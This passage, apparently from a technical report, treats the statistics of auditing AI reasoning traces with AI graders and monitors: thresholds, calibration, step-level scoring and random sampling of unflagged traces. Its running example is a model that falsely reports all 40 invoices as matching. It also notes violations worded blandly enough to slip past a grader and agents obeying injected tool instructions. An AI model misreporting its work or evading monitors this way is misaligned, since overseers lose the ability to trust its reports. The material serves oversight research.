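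The advantage became less consistent as the review rate rose. At 10%, it was statistically clear in only four of the six cases, and by 20% it had disappeared for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K.

It also depended on training the probe for the setting where it would be used. In all six cases where Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and applied it to the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The judge's own score, which needed no training, beat the transferred probe in five of the six. The cause is unclear, because the models' numerical precision and answer length limit changed along with the dataset. But real deployments also change several things at once, so an auditor should retest a trained grader after any such change. Training the probe also took thousands of answers known to be right or wrong, which are easy to get in mathematics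 but very hard to get for rare violations.

Other researchers have found even larger gaps between ranking and detection. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues whose precision fell to 7.6% at a 2% attack rate had an AUROC of 0.879. One of Gao's probes predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Part of that gap exists because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to cases with up to ten attempts each.

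Training a grader for the range of false-positive rates the auditor will use may help. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 81% of cases, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at 5% cut the catch rate from 72% to 57%. A simpler improvement is to report the catch rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) does alongside AUROC. For the running example, the most useful figure would be the catch rate with 500 reviews.

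### When too many traces share the top score

The running example assumes that every trace gets a different score, but many AI graders give whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Suppose the example's grader gave a 10 to the top 2% of clean traces. On the example's curves, 83 violations would also get a 10, leaving 2,081 traces tied for 500 reviews. If reviewers chose among them at random, they would find about 20 violations instead of 65.

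No threshold could bring this grader's false-positive rate below 2%, because any threshold that flags at least one trace must flag every trace that scored 10. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum rate the saturation floor. They tested monitors that scored about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents from 1 to 10, and they set a maximum false-positive rate of 10%. Some monitors exceeded that maximum at every threshold. On attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent read, the lowest achievable false-positive rate was 63% for one monitor and 86% for another.

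A finer scale would not have helped those two monitors, since their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.51, barely better than chance. They were probably reacting to the malicious instructions, which were the same in the clean transcripts, although there the agent had refused to follow them. When Pramod and colleagues asked the first monitor to judge the agent's current action instead, its AUROC rose to 0.985 and it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit. An auditor who finds many clean traces at the top of the scale should check what the grader is responding to before changing the scale.

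If the grader is sound but its scores are coarse, choosing at random among the tied traces at least keeps the number of reviews within budget. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also allows this, with tied cases flagged at whatever probability brings the false-positive rate to its limit. Gulati and Wunder also broke ties at random and averaged their results over the possible choices. Random selection is safer than taking tied traces in order of arrival, because those that arrive late in the week might then never be reviewed. But it can't recover information that the grader has discarded, and only 4% of the tied traces in the example contain violations.

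Finer scores can separate some traces that would otherwise tie. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings from most of their monitors, which allows values between whole marks. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the probability a model gives each possible mark. Suppose a grader gives one trace a 95% chance of deserving a 10 and a 5% chance of deserving an 8, and gives another 55% and 45%. Both get a 10 if the grader reports only its most likely mark, but their average marks are 9.9 and 9.1, so a reviewer would know which to open first.

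Asking for marks out of 100 may add noise. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI graders agreed with people most closely on a scale of 0 to 5. The spread of marks also depends on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two OpenAI models spread their marks for mathematical solutions across a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen models gave most solutions nearly full marks. Rewording the instructions changed the OpenAI models' marks but had little effect on how they ranked the solutions. Before deploying a grader, auditors can plot its scores on ordinary traffic to check whether they cluster near the top.

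### Calibrating a threshold with a guarantee

An auditor can also choose a threshold by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a widely cited method for this with a statistical guarantee. AI judges chose the better of two texts and reported their confidence. If a cheap judge's confidence fell below a threshold, the case went to a stronger judge. If no judge was confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

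To set the threshold for a single judge, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have labelled.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, so that only the judge's most confident verdicts count, and measure how often those verdicts disagree with the human labels.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate, which allows for the small number of cases.
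4. Relax the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the upper limit exceeds the target.

The confidence limit makes a big difference to how often a system meets its target. In a test on summaries of online posts, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people, used 500 labelled cases, and repeated the process with 1,000 random splits of the data. Their system gave a verdict on 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of runs. GPT-4 met it in only 48% of runs when they set its threshold from the measured disagreement rate alone, with no allowance for chance, and in 42% when they took its stated confidence at face value.

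The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human labellers, so it doesn't protect against mistakes they share. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold becomes less strict. Gao's results show what can happen when new cases differ. A threshold that should have kept false alarms below about 9% produced 19% on the test set. If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have occurred about once in 600 tries.

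Several papers have since extended the approach. *SCOPE* (2026) applies conformal methods, which set thresholds with guaranteed error rates, to choosing between two answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and flags the case for a human only if it is still unsure. Its guarantee still assumes that calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the experiments did not include the human reviewers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also guarantees agreement with people, but warns against treating such guarantees as certificates of correctness. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines when such guarantees are impossible.

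A more basic problem is that when violations are rare, a grader can meet an agreement target without catching any of them. In the running example, a grader that cleared every trace without reading it would agree with careful reviewers 99.9% of the time, enough to meet a 90% or 99% target. An auditor instead needs a guarantee about the catch rate or the residual risk, and calibrating for the catch rate requires known violations.

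A random calibration set of 500 traces, the size that Jung and colleagues used, would have about a 61% chance of containing no violations. Collecting 50 violations by random sampling would take about 50,000 reviews, or nearly two years of the company's entire review budget. Reviewing flagged traces would find violations much faster, but only the kind that the grader already catches. The auditor could also provoke violations, but these may not resemble real ones.

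Even a large calibration set may contain less information than it appears to. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent, because a grader that misreads one is likely to misread the rest. The paper also notes that separate 95% guarantees don't provide a joint 95% guarantee. An auditor with ten principles who wants to be 95% confident about all ten together could require 99.5% confidence for each, which takes more labels.

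### A fixed cut-off or the top 500 each week

In a normal week, a fixed cut-off of 2.62 and a rule of reviewing the 500 highest-scoring traces select the same cases. They select different cases when the traffic, the grader or the model's behaviour changes. The table shows what would happen then, assuming that the company still had only 500 reviews and that reviewers under the fixed cut-off opened flags in order of arrival until the budget ran out.

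| Change | Flags above the fixed cut-off | Violations caught under the fixed cut-off | Violations caught by the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 500 | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Twice as much traffic | 1,000 | 65 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 1,770 | 23 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Ten times as many violations | 1,080 | 300 of 1,000 | 428 of 1,000 |

The top-500 rule does at least as well every time because it sends the 500 most suspicious traces to review. It is also unaffected by any change that moves all scores equally, such as an update that makes the grader harsher on every trace by the same amount. If the scores had fallen by 0.5 instead, the fixed cut-off would have flagged only about 130 traces, leaving most of the review capacity unused.

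A threshold set once on early data can later raise far more false alarms than intended. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies monitors that look for groups of accounts working together to copy an AI model. Thresholds set once on early weeks were supposed to raise a false alarm in 1% of later weeks with no copying campaign, but did so in 12%.

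A public-health team at Carnegie Mellon University abandoned fixed alert thresholds partly because reviewers couldn't tell whether a run of dull alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold, and so went back to searching the data by hand. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thresholds also needed constant adjustment and produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The team replaced them with a system that ranked up to five million data points a day by how unusual they were. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with the old system. This gain can't be attributed to ranking alone, because the team also redesigned the interface and the old system had depended on manual searching.

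The top-500 rule has its own weakness, which is that the queue length never changes. If traffic doubles, the catch rate falls from 65% to 55%, but reviewers still see 500 traces and may not notice the problem. They would find more violations, and the chance of a violation in the last trace they opened would rise from 2.8% to 6%. That would raise the value of another review to about $480, which strongly supports a larger budget. If violations became ten times as common, precision would rise from 13% to 86%. An auditor who uses the top-500 rule should therefore track these figures each week, along with the number of traces above a fixed score. A sudden change in that number could come from the model or the grader, and reviewers can help tell which by checking whether the extra high-scoring traces contain violations.

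A weekly ranking isn't complete until the week ends, so a serious violation on Monday could go unreviewed for days. The company could send any trace that scored above 3.8 for immediate review and rank the rest at the end of the week. About 28 traces a week would exceed that threshold, and about three-quarters of them would contain violations. The invoice trace scored 3.1, so it would wait for the weekly ranking.

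## What changes when reasoning is graded step by step?

A grader that scores only whole traces has to wait until the model has finished, even when a case is urgent. A step-level grader scores each step as the model writes it. In the invoice trace, the fault is in the step where the model decides to report that all 40 invoices match. A step-level grader could flag that step before the report went out, and the company could hold the report until someone had checked it.

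Step scores also show the reviewer where to look. If that cut the average review from 15 minutes to three, the company's 125 hours would cover 2,500 traces a week instead of 500. If the whole-trace grader still selected the traces, reviewers would see about 85 of the 100 weekly violations instead of 65.

These benefits shrink as traces get longer, which is when reviewers need them most. *StepShield* (2026) tests whether graders spot a rogue AI agent early enough to intervene. An AI judge scored 0.71 on runs of three to eight steps but only 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. It did better when it saw the current step and the five before it than when it saw the current step alone or the full history. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods found the critical step in an agent's failure in 35% to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones.

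### How false alarms add up

Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of clean steps, and one flagged step is enough to flag the whole trace. If the grader's mistakes are independent, then for a clean trace of *n* steps:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 200 steps, the chance is 18%. The company would get about 18,000 false alarms a week, 36 times its review budget.

Traces of that length are common. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split small models' reasoning into steps at each blank line. The models wrote dozens of steps per trace, sometimes over 100, without extended thinking, and hundreds to over 1,000 with it. At 1,000 steps, the same grader would flag 63% of clean traces.

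If the flags had to fit into 500 reviews, the step-level grader could wrongly flag only about one clean step in 41,000, and a threshold that strict would miss most violations. Suppose step scores follow the running example's curves, with clean steps centred on 0 and the one faulty step in each violation centred on 3. The 500 reviews would then catch about 15 violations, compared with 65 for the whole-trace grader. Even 2,500 three-minute reviews would catch only about 27.

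The step grader would have to give faulty steps an average score of about 4.5 to match the whole-trace grader. That may be possible, since a fault could stand out more when the grader assesses one step at a time. If it can't, the company would do better to choose traces by their whole-trace scores and use the step scores only to guide the reviewer.

The 18% figure is close to the maximum of 20%, which would require that no trace had more than one wrong flag. Real mistakes often cluster, which lowers the share of clean traces affected. For example, an odd notation might cause wrong flags throughout one trace and appear in no others. If wrong flags always came in groups of ten within a trace, the same 0.1% rate would affect only 2% of clean traces. If the grader wrongly flagged either every step of a trace or none, it would affect 0.1%.

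Checking several principles at each step increases the share of clean traces that are flagged. Ten principles over 200 steps make 2,000 checks, and if each has an independent 0.1% false-positive rate, the grader will flag 86% of clean traces. Related principles, such as "do not invent evidence" and "do not overstate certainty", will often produce false positives on the same steps, so the real figure should be lower. An auditor can't work out this overlap from the per-step rate, and should instead measure how many clean traces the whole procedure flags.

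*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly mistakes can cluster. Its tool, ReasonDiag, splits reasoning into sentences, maps how they depend on one another, and checks them with web searches and formal logic. In a test on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, it caught an average of 80% of the faulty sentences in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. About 44% of the wrong flags had spread from an earlier wrong flag. One trace had runs of 18 and 98 consecutive flagged sentences. The shorter run began when the fact-checker rejected a claim about triangular numbers because it had found a similar but different claim online.

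If any flag sends a trace to a human, a run of 98 wrong flags takes no more work to review than a single one, as long as the reviewer can see where the run began. ReasonDiag draws the links that show this, and its 16 test users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. One of them said finding the cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The study did not measure how much time the tool saved, so it doesn't show that a three-minute review is realistic.

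### Ways to combine step scores

Flagging a trace because of one bad step means scoring it by its highest step score. The auditor could instead use the mean step score or count the steps above a cut-off. The table shows how many of the company's 100 violations each rule would catch with 500 reviews, if every trace had 200 steps and the steps' scores varied independently. In one case, each violation has a single faulty step that scores 3 on average. In the other, each has 40 slightly suspicious steps that score 1 on average.

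| Rule | Caught: one faulty step | Caught: 40 slightly suspicious steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest step score | 15 | 5 |
| Mean of all step scores | 1 | 58 |
| Number of steps scoring above 2 | 1 | 36 |

An audit based only on the highest step score misses violations that build up gradually. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes an agent that finished adjusting a computer's volume at step four and then kept taking plausible confirmation steps. No single step was suspicious enough to trigger the alarm, but a score that added up small deviations triggered it at step six.

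The mean has the opposite weakness, because 199 clean steps dilute one faulty step. Counting flags also misses isolated faults, and it is the rule most vulnerable to mistakes that spread from one step to the next. Under this rule, ReasonDiag's run of 98 wrong flags would count as overwhelming evidence. An auditor who counts flags should count only those that don't depend on an earlier one.

If the auditor doesn't know which kind of violation to expect, the company could use half its reviews on the traces with the highest single scores and half on those with the highest mean scores. It would catch about 12 violations in the first case and 50 in the second.

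Researchers have studied similar choices for process reward models, which score each step of a solution so that a system can pick the best of several attempts. One common rule multiplies the steps' probabilities of being correct, which penalises long solutions. If every step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a 20-step solution scores 98% and a 200-step solution scores 82%. The geometric mean removes this penalty by taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of steps. *Grounding the Score* (2026) favours it partly because one very low score still pulls it down, but this effect fades in long traces. Changing one step's probability from 99.9% to 1% lowers the geometric mean to 0.63 over ten steps, but only to 0.976 over 200.

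In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested how much the rule for combining step scores matters when the scores stay the same. The test deleted a step from one solution, put the edited copy among 32 candidates and checked whether the system's choice changed. Multiplying the scores made the choice less stable than taking their geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and mathematics benchmark, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. With one scoring model, the two rules chose different solutions to 216 of 500 harder problems but got almost the same number right (372 and 369). Similarly, two audits with the same catch rate could send quite different traces to reviewers.

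A second reading of the whole trace can catch faults that show only when steps are compared. In the invoice trace, "31 match" and "nine are unreadable" are both true, and a grader would need to see them to know that "report that all 40 match" is wrong. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) judges a coding agent's completed run against a rubric instead of scoring each step.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) has one verifier work forward through a solution and another work backward, and treats an error found by either as grounds for revision. This catches more errors if the two verifiers miss different ones, but it can nearly double the false alarms. *PRISM* (2026) combines the share of sound steps with a verdict on the final answer, and doesn't let the step scores override that verdict. This makes sense for choosing correct answers but would suit an audit badly, because a trace that reached a correct answer through invented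 evidence would still get a good score.

### Thresholds for long traces

If the auditor applies the same step threshold to every trace, long traces will fill the queue because they have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold with length can prevent this. On the example's curves, keeping the false-positive rate at 0.44% per trace requires a step threshold of about 3.5 for 20 steps, 4.1 for 200 and 4.4 for 1,000. But the chance of catching a faulty step that scores 3 on average then falls from 30% to 14% and 7%. Keeping false-positive rates equal therefore makes the audit much weaker on long traces, which also give the model more opportunities to break a principle. A better approach would be to use reviewed cases to estimate how likely a violation is at each combination of score and length, and rank traces by that likelihood.

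Statisticians have general corrections for running many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so a 0.44% limit over 200 steps becomes 0.0022% per step. It works no matter how the errors are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they cluster. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. It ranks the results from most to least suspicious and loosens its cut-off as more of them qualify.

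Du and colleagues compared this procedure with an alternative. They wanted to know which reasoning steps changed where a model ended up, which is a different question from whether a step breaks a principle. From each step, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than ten percentage points. They then tried three ways of finding such steps in simulated traces:

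| Method | Traces wrongly flagged when nothing changed | Chance of finding a 20-point change |
|---|---|---|
| Test each step separately | 14–25% | 38–42% |
| Add the Benjamini–Hochberg correction | at most 0.2% | at most 5% |
| Pool neighbouring steps | under 0.04% | 73–77% |

The correction fixed the false alarms but left the test almost unable to detect a change of this size. Pooling did better on both measures because it compared whole stretches of the trace before and after a possible change. Du and colleagues also adjusted its strictness for trace length, using simulated traces as long as the real ones. Long traces usually needed a stricter setting. On real traces, 97% to 99% of the steps that pooling selected held up when the team repeated the analysis on the other half of the data, compared with 10% to 36% for separate tests.

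An auditor could pool graders' scores in the same way, but this would help only where suspicion lasts for several steps. Du and colleagues' method never labels a one-step spike, so it would probably miss the invoice violation. It might work well for an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden goal.

Grading only the important steps would also reduce the number of tests, but graders struggle to identify those steps from the text. Du and colleagues trained models to identify them and checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. A separate problem is that written steps may not reflect the actual computation of the model that wrote them.

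### The same solutions graded both ways

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared stepwise and whole-trace grading directly. Three advanced models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 had no errors and 107 contained an error, including 24 that still reached the right answer. Eight AI graders judged the solutions under several conditions. In the "blind" condition, the grader saw the problem and the whole solution. In the stepwise condition, it saw each step with the earlier ones but not the later ones, and a solution counted as flagged if the grader flagged any of its steps. Other conditions gave the grader the reference answer as an unverified suggestion, as a known fact, or after its first verdict.

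| Average of eight graders | Whole solution, blind | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38% | 42% |
| First error located exactly | 26% | 20% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the specificity, which is the share of clean solutions the grader passes. Guessing would score 0.5. Stepwise grading did slightly worse on all three measures, even at locating the error, which is supposed to be its strength. The difference in balanced accuracy is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the blind condition (0.605 to 0.666) includes the stepwise result.

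The stepwise graders seem to have done worse because they missed more errors, not because false alarms accumulated. Average specificity works out to about 65% in both conditions. The solutions were also short, with a median of 10 to 12.5 steps among the faulty ones, so there were few chances for false alarms to accumulate.

The choice of grader mattered far more. In the stepwise condition, specificity ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore flagged 82% of the clean solutions, compared with 92% when it graded whole solutions, while Fable 5 flagged 3.3%. If the clean solutions had about ten steps each, Fable 5 flagged roughly 0.3% per step, and at that rate it would flag about half of all clean 200-step traces.

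Yeadon and colleagues warn that their two conditions differ in several ways. Stepwise grading hid the rest of the solution, broke up the text and required a separate decision at every step, and any of these could have caused the gap. They treat the result as evidence that monitoring a model while it works can be harder than judging finished work, but not as a measure of how much harder.

The results also show why a reviewer shouldn't read only the flagged step. When the graders correctly flagged a faulty solution in the blind condition, they named the right step only about 42% of the time. Some of this reflects real ambiguity, since pairs of human annotators in a pilot study agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86% of the time, but on its exact location only 43% of the time.

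Graders can also flag faults that aren't there. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a wrong answer as the correct one, the share of clean solutions flagged by seven graders rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the middle of the reasoning. The graders had apparently detected that the conclusion didn't match and then picked a step to mark as wrong. A true reference answer raised balanced accuracy to 0.796, but there was no evidence that it helped with solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

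### More detail, more false alarms

Whole-trace grading doesn't fully avoid the problem of length. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke one, and when it broke one, the evidence always included a review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice, from no account to a step-by-step walkthrough stating that everything had been checked. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the name of its restaurant.

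The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews had no labels, the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the detailed one. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (how well they could tell good from bad) hardly changed, but their criterion (how much doubt they needed before rejecting) fell. On the running example's curves, this would be like lowering the threshold without changing the distance between the curves.

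The effect varied greatly between models. False alarms rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% in two Claude models, but from 58% to 96% in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Many of the wrong rejections happened because the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three more susceptible models when the account was most elaborate, but false alarms in those models still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

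The study was small and covered only one domain. The accounts came from templates, so they may not resemble real reasoning. The faults were easy to find, so the study can't show whether a detailed account would help or hinder an overseer looking for a hidden fault. Length alone probably doesn't explain the effect, since the longest account caused no more false alarms than the second longest.

The result still matters for a company that reviews its 500 highest-scoring traces. If every score rises by the same amount, the company reviews the same traces as before. But if only detailed traces score higher, clean ones could displace brief traces that contain violations. An auditor can check for this by comparing false-positive rates for brief and detailed traces. Labelling each scan and bank entry with its invoice number can also make grading easier.

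### Splitting the rubric instead of the trace

An auditor can also ask the grader a separate question about each principle. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea at the research organisation RAND, using five models to grade open-ended work that experts had already scored. The simplest method gave the model the whole rubric in one prompt. Another, criteria decomposition, split the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria.

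Decomposition increased the average error for all five models on both benchmarks where the team tried it, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4.1's error rose from 13.4% to 13.6% of the scale when it graded student essays, and from 9.8% to 23.5% when it graded responses to harmful requests. The team had set the weights using artificial examples and suspected that the weights fitted those examples too closely, which may explain some of the increase.

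A simpler method asked for a yes or no on each item in a list and added up the answers. On biology questions, it reduced the error for the three smaller models and increased it for the two larger ones, though most of these differences could be due to chance. On records of AI agents ordering DNA, the material most like a reasoning trace, it increased the error for all five models.

These findings don't apply directly to step-level scoring. When a rubric is split, the grader answers a narrower question and still sees the whole text, but splitting a trace removes context without narrowing the question. Dev and colleagues also measured average error on a scale, which is a poor guide to how well a grader ranks rare violations, and they tested older models without extended reasoning. Their results are more relevant to whether to check ten principles in one prompt or in ten. Separate prompts cost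 more and create more chances for a false alarm, so an auditor should use them only if they catch more violations within the same 500 reviews.

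## What can a random sample of unflagged reasoning show?

Reviewers who read only flagged traces never see the grader's misses, so they could overlook a large rise in violations. Suppose the company's reviewers read the 400 highest-scoring traces each week, and its models start producing another 1,000 violations a week, worded so blandly that they score like clean traces. Only about three of these would reach the queue. Reviewers would confirm about 65 violations instead of 61, a difference well within normal weekly variation, while more than 1,000 went unflagged. If they also read 100 unflagged traces picked at random each week, they would have a 65% chance of finding a violation among them in the first week and a 96% chance within three weeks.

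Every unflagged trace has the same chance of entering the random sample, regardless of its grader score. On average, the sample therefore contains the same share of violations as all unflagged traffic, however poor the grader is. Software should select the traces, because reviewers who look for "typical" ones will tend to pick those that are short or familiar.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes an oversight scheme of this kind. An AI auditor flags answers it classifies as wrong, and a judge, who may be a human, reviews every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. When the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both the auditor and the model that wrote the answer can incur a penalty, so the auditor has no incentive to leave errors unflagged.

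The paper also points out that the judged answers are not a representative sample. In the running example, about 61 of the 500 reviewed traces (12%) would contain a violation, although the true rate is 0.1%. To estimate the total, the auditor has to count each flagged violation once and each violation from the random sample 996 times, because the 100 sampled traces represent 99,600 unflagged ones.

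### What 100 clean traces prove

If a share *p* of the unflagged traces contain a violation, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Solving for *p* gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can only rule out a risk above about 3%.

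The company is in the same position. Moving 100 of its 500 reviews to random sampling lowers the expected number of violations caught from about 65 to 61 and leaves about 39 among the 99,600 unflagged traces. The random sample will contain no violations in 96% of weeks. Such a result shows only that the residual risk is below 2.95%, so there could be up to 2,940 missed violations, about 75 times the true number.

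Showing that the rate of violations in unflagged reasoning is below 0.1% takes 2,995 reviews that find no violations, the same number as for a false-positive rate. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the violations they read, they would detect a true rate of 0.1% as 0.08%, and the number of reviews needed rises to about 3,740.

Traffic volume makes almost no difference to these figures, as long as the sample is a small part of the traffic. One hundred clean traces give a limit of about 3% whether the company writes 100,000 traces a week or 100 million. But 3% of 100 million traces is up to 3 million violations a week, so a large company needs a much lower percentage to put the same limit on the number of violations.

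Small samples are more useful when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an organisation's staff still understand the research that AI does for them. If 25% of audits would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reviewers would need to read about 11,900 random traces for the same chance of seeing one of the company's missed violations. The audits are mainly meant to catch a systematic loss of understanding, which a small sample can detect. An AI grader that had stopped working altogether would be harder to detect this way, because even then only one unflagged trace in 1,000 would contain a violation.

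### The upper limit is not an estimate

Using the upper limit as the auditor's best guess can lead to bad decisions, even if it seems cautious. With the earlier figures of $25 a review, $10,000 a violation and 80% recognition, a residual risk of 2.95% would make a random review worth $236, so the company would conclude that it should read all 100,000 traces. At the true rate, a random review averts about $3 of losses, which is less than the $25 it costs.

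*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to upper limits in general and recommends a Bayesian analysis instead, which combines the sample with what the analyst already knew. It favours priors based on real information, partly because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting estimates. After 100 clean traces, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives about 0.5%. Both are far above the true 0.039% because 100 traces are too few to outweigh the prior.

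An informative prior would help the company decide how much to spend, but relying on it for assurance is risky. Most of the auditor's prior information about misses comes from tests of the grader, and the random sample is meant to check whether those test results hold in real traffic. An auditor could reasonably use the prior for budgeting and report the plain upper limit alongside it.

### Dividing the budget

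The table compares different splits of the 500 weekly reviews. The last column gives the total number of catches the company would forgo before it had 3,000 random reviews.

| Random reviews a week | Violations caught a week | Upper limit after one clean week | Weeks to reach 3,000 | Catches forgone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | None | Never | None |
| 50 | 63 | 5.8% | 60 | 90 |
| 100 | 61 | 3.0% | 30 | 100 |
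| 250 | 55 | 1.2% | 12 | 120 |
| 500 | Fewer than 1 | 0.6% | 6 | 390 |

Moving the first 100 reviews to the random sample loses few catches because the flagged traces they replace are the least suspicious in the queue. Moving all 500 would get the answer in six weeks but would let nearly every violation through during that time. Of these options, 250 seems a good choice for a new model, when the auditor knows least about what the grader misses. It takes 12 weeks instead of 30 and loses only about 20 more catches in total. After that the company could return to 100 or 50.

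### When the sample contains a violation

If reviewers find violations in the sample, the upper limit is the violation rate at which a sample would contain that many or fewer only 5% of the time. For a sample of size *n*, the limit is roughly 4.7 ÷ *n* with one violation and 6.3 ÷ *n* with two.

| Violations found | Upper limit from 100 traces | Traces needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
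| 0 | 2.95% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 6,290 |

According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, one shortcoming of the rule of three is that its simple formula, 3 ÷ *n*, no longer applies once an event has occurred.

A missed violation can also help auditors find similar ones, possibly dozens. If the invoice trace had scored 1.2 and turned up in a random sample, the auditor could search the rest of the traffic for other reports that contradict the reasoning behind them. Violations found this way shouldn't go into the estimate, however, because they weren't sampled at random.

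### Pooling samples over time

At 100 random reviews a week, the company reaches 3,000 in 30 weeks. If all of them are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the average residual risk over the period was below 0.1%. This holds even if the risk varied from week to week, provided traffic was steady. If traffic varies, the auditor should sample in proportion to each week's traffic or reweight the results.

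The claim about the average doesn't rule out one very bad week. Twenty-nine weeks with no missed violations followed by a week with 3,000 would also average 0.1%, and the 100 traces sampled from that last week would have about a 5% chance of containing none. To apply the pooled result to the current week or the next, the auditor must assume that the model, the grader, the principles and the way people use the model have stayed much the same.

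That assumption may not hold for thirty weeks, because a company may replace its model more than once in that time. Restarting the count after a major update is safest, but the limit then goes back to 3% after the first clean week. The auditor could instead argue that the update was too small to matter, but would need other evidence, such as tests of the old and new models on the same tasks.

The auditor shouldn't average separate weekly limits. Thirty clean weeks give 30 limits of about 3%, which still average about 3%, even though the pooled sample supports a limit of 0.1%. Each limit allows for an unlucky sample that week, but it is very unlikely that all 30 samples were unlucky. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same problem in medicine, where combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level.

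### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

Most of the company's missed violations score only a little below the threshold, which is about 2.71 with 400 flagged reviews. Only 6.4% of the unflagged traces score between 1.5 and 2.71, but they include 32 of the 39 missed violations. If reviewers drew 50 of their 100 random traces from this band and 50 from below it, they would find a missed violation about once every four weeks, instead of once every 26.

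The auditor then has to reweight the results. Each week, a sampled trace from the band stands for about 127 traces, and one from below it stands for about 1,865. Suppose that after 30 weeks reviewers have found seven violations in the band and none below it. The reweighted estimate is 30 missed violations a week, fairly close to the true 39. Without reweighting, the estimate would be about 230 a week, based on seven violations in 3,000 sampled traces.

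This method gives a better estimate of missed violations but a weaker upper limit on their number. Reviewers have now read only 1,500 traces from below the band, so that region alone could contain up to about 190 missed violations a week. A simple random sample of 3,000 clean traces would have limited the total to about 100. The auditor learns more about violations the grader nearly flagged, but less about those it scored as harmless.

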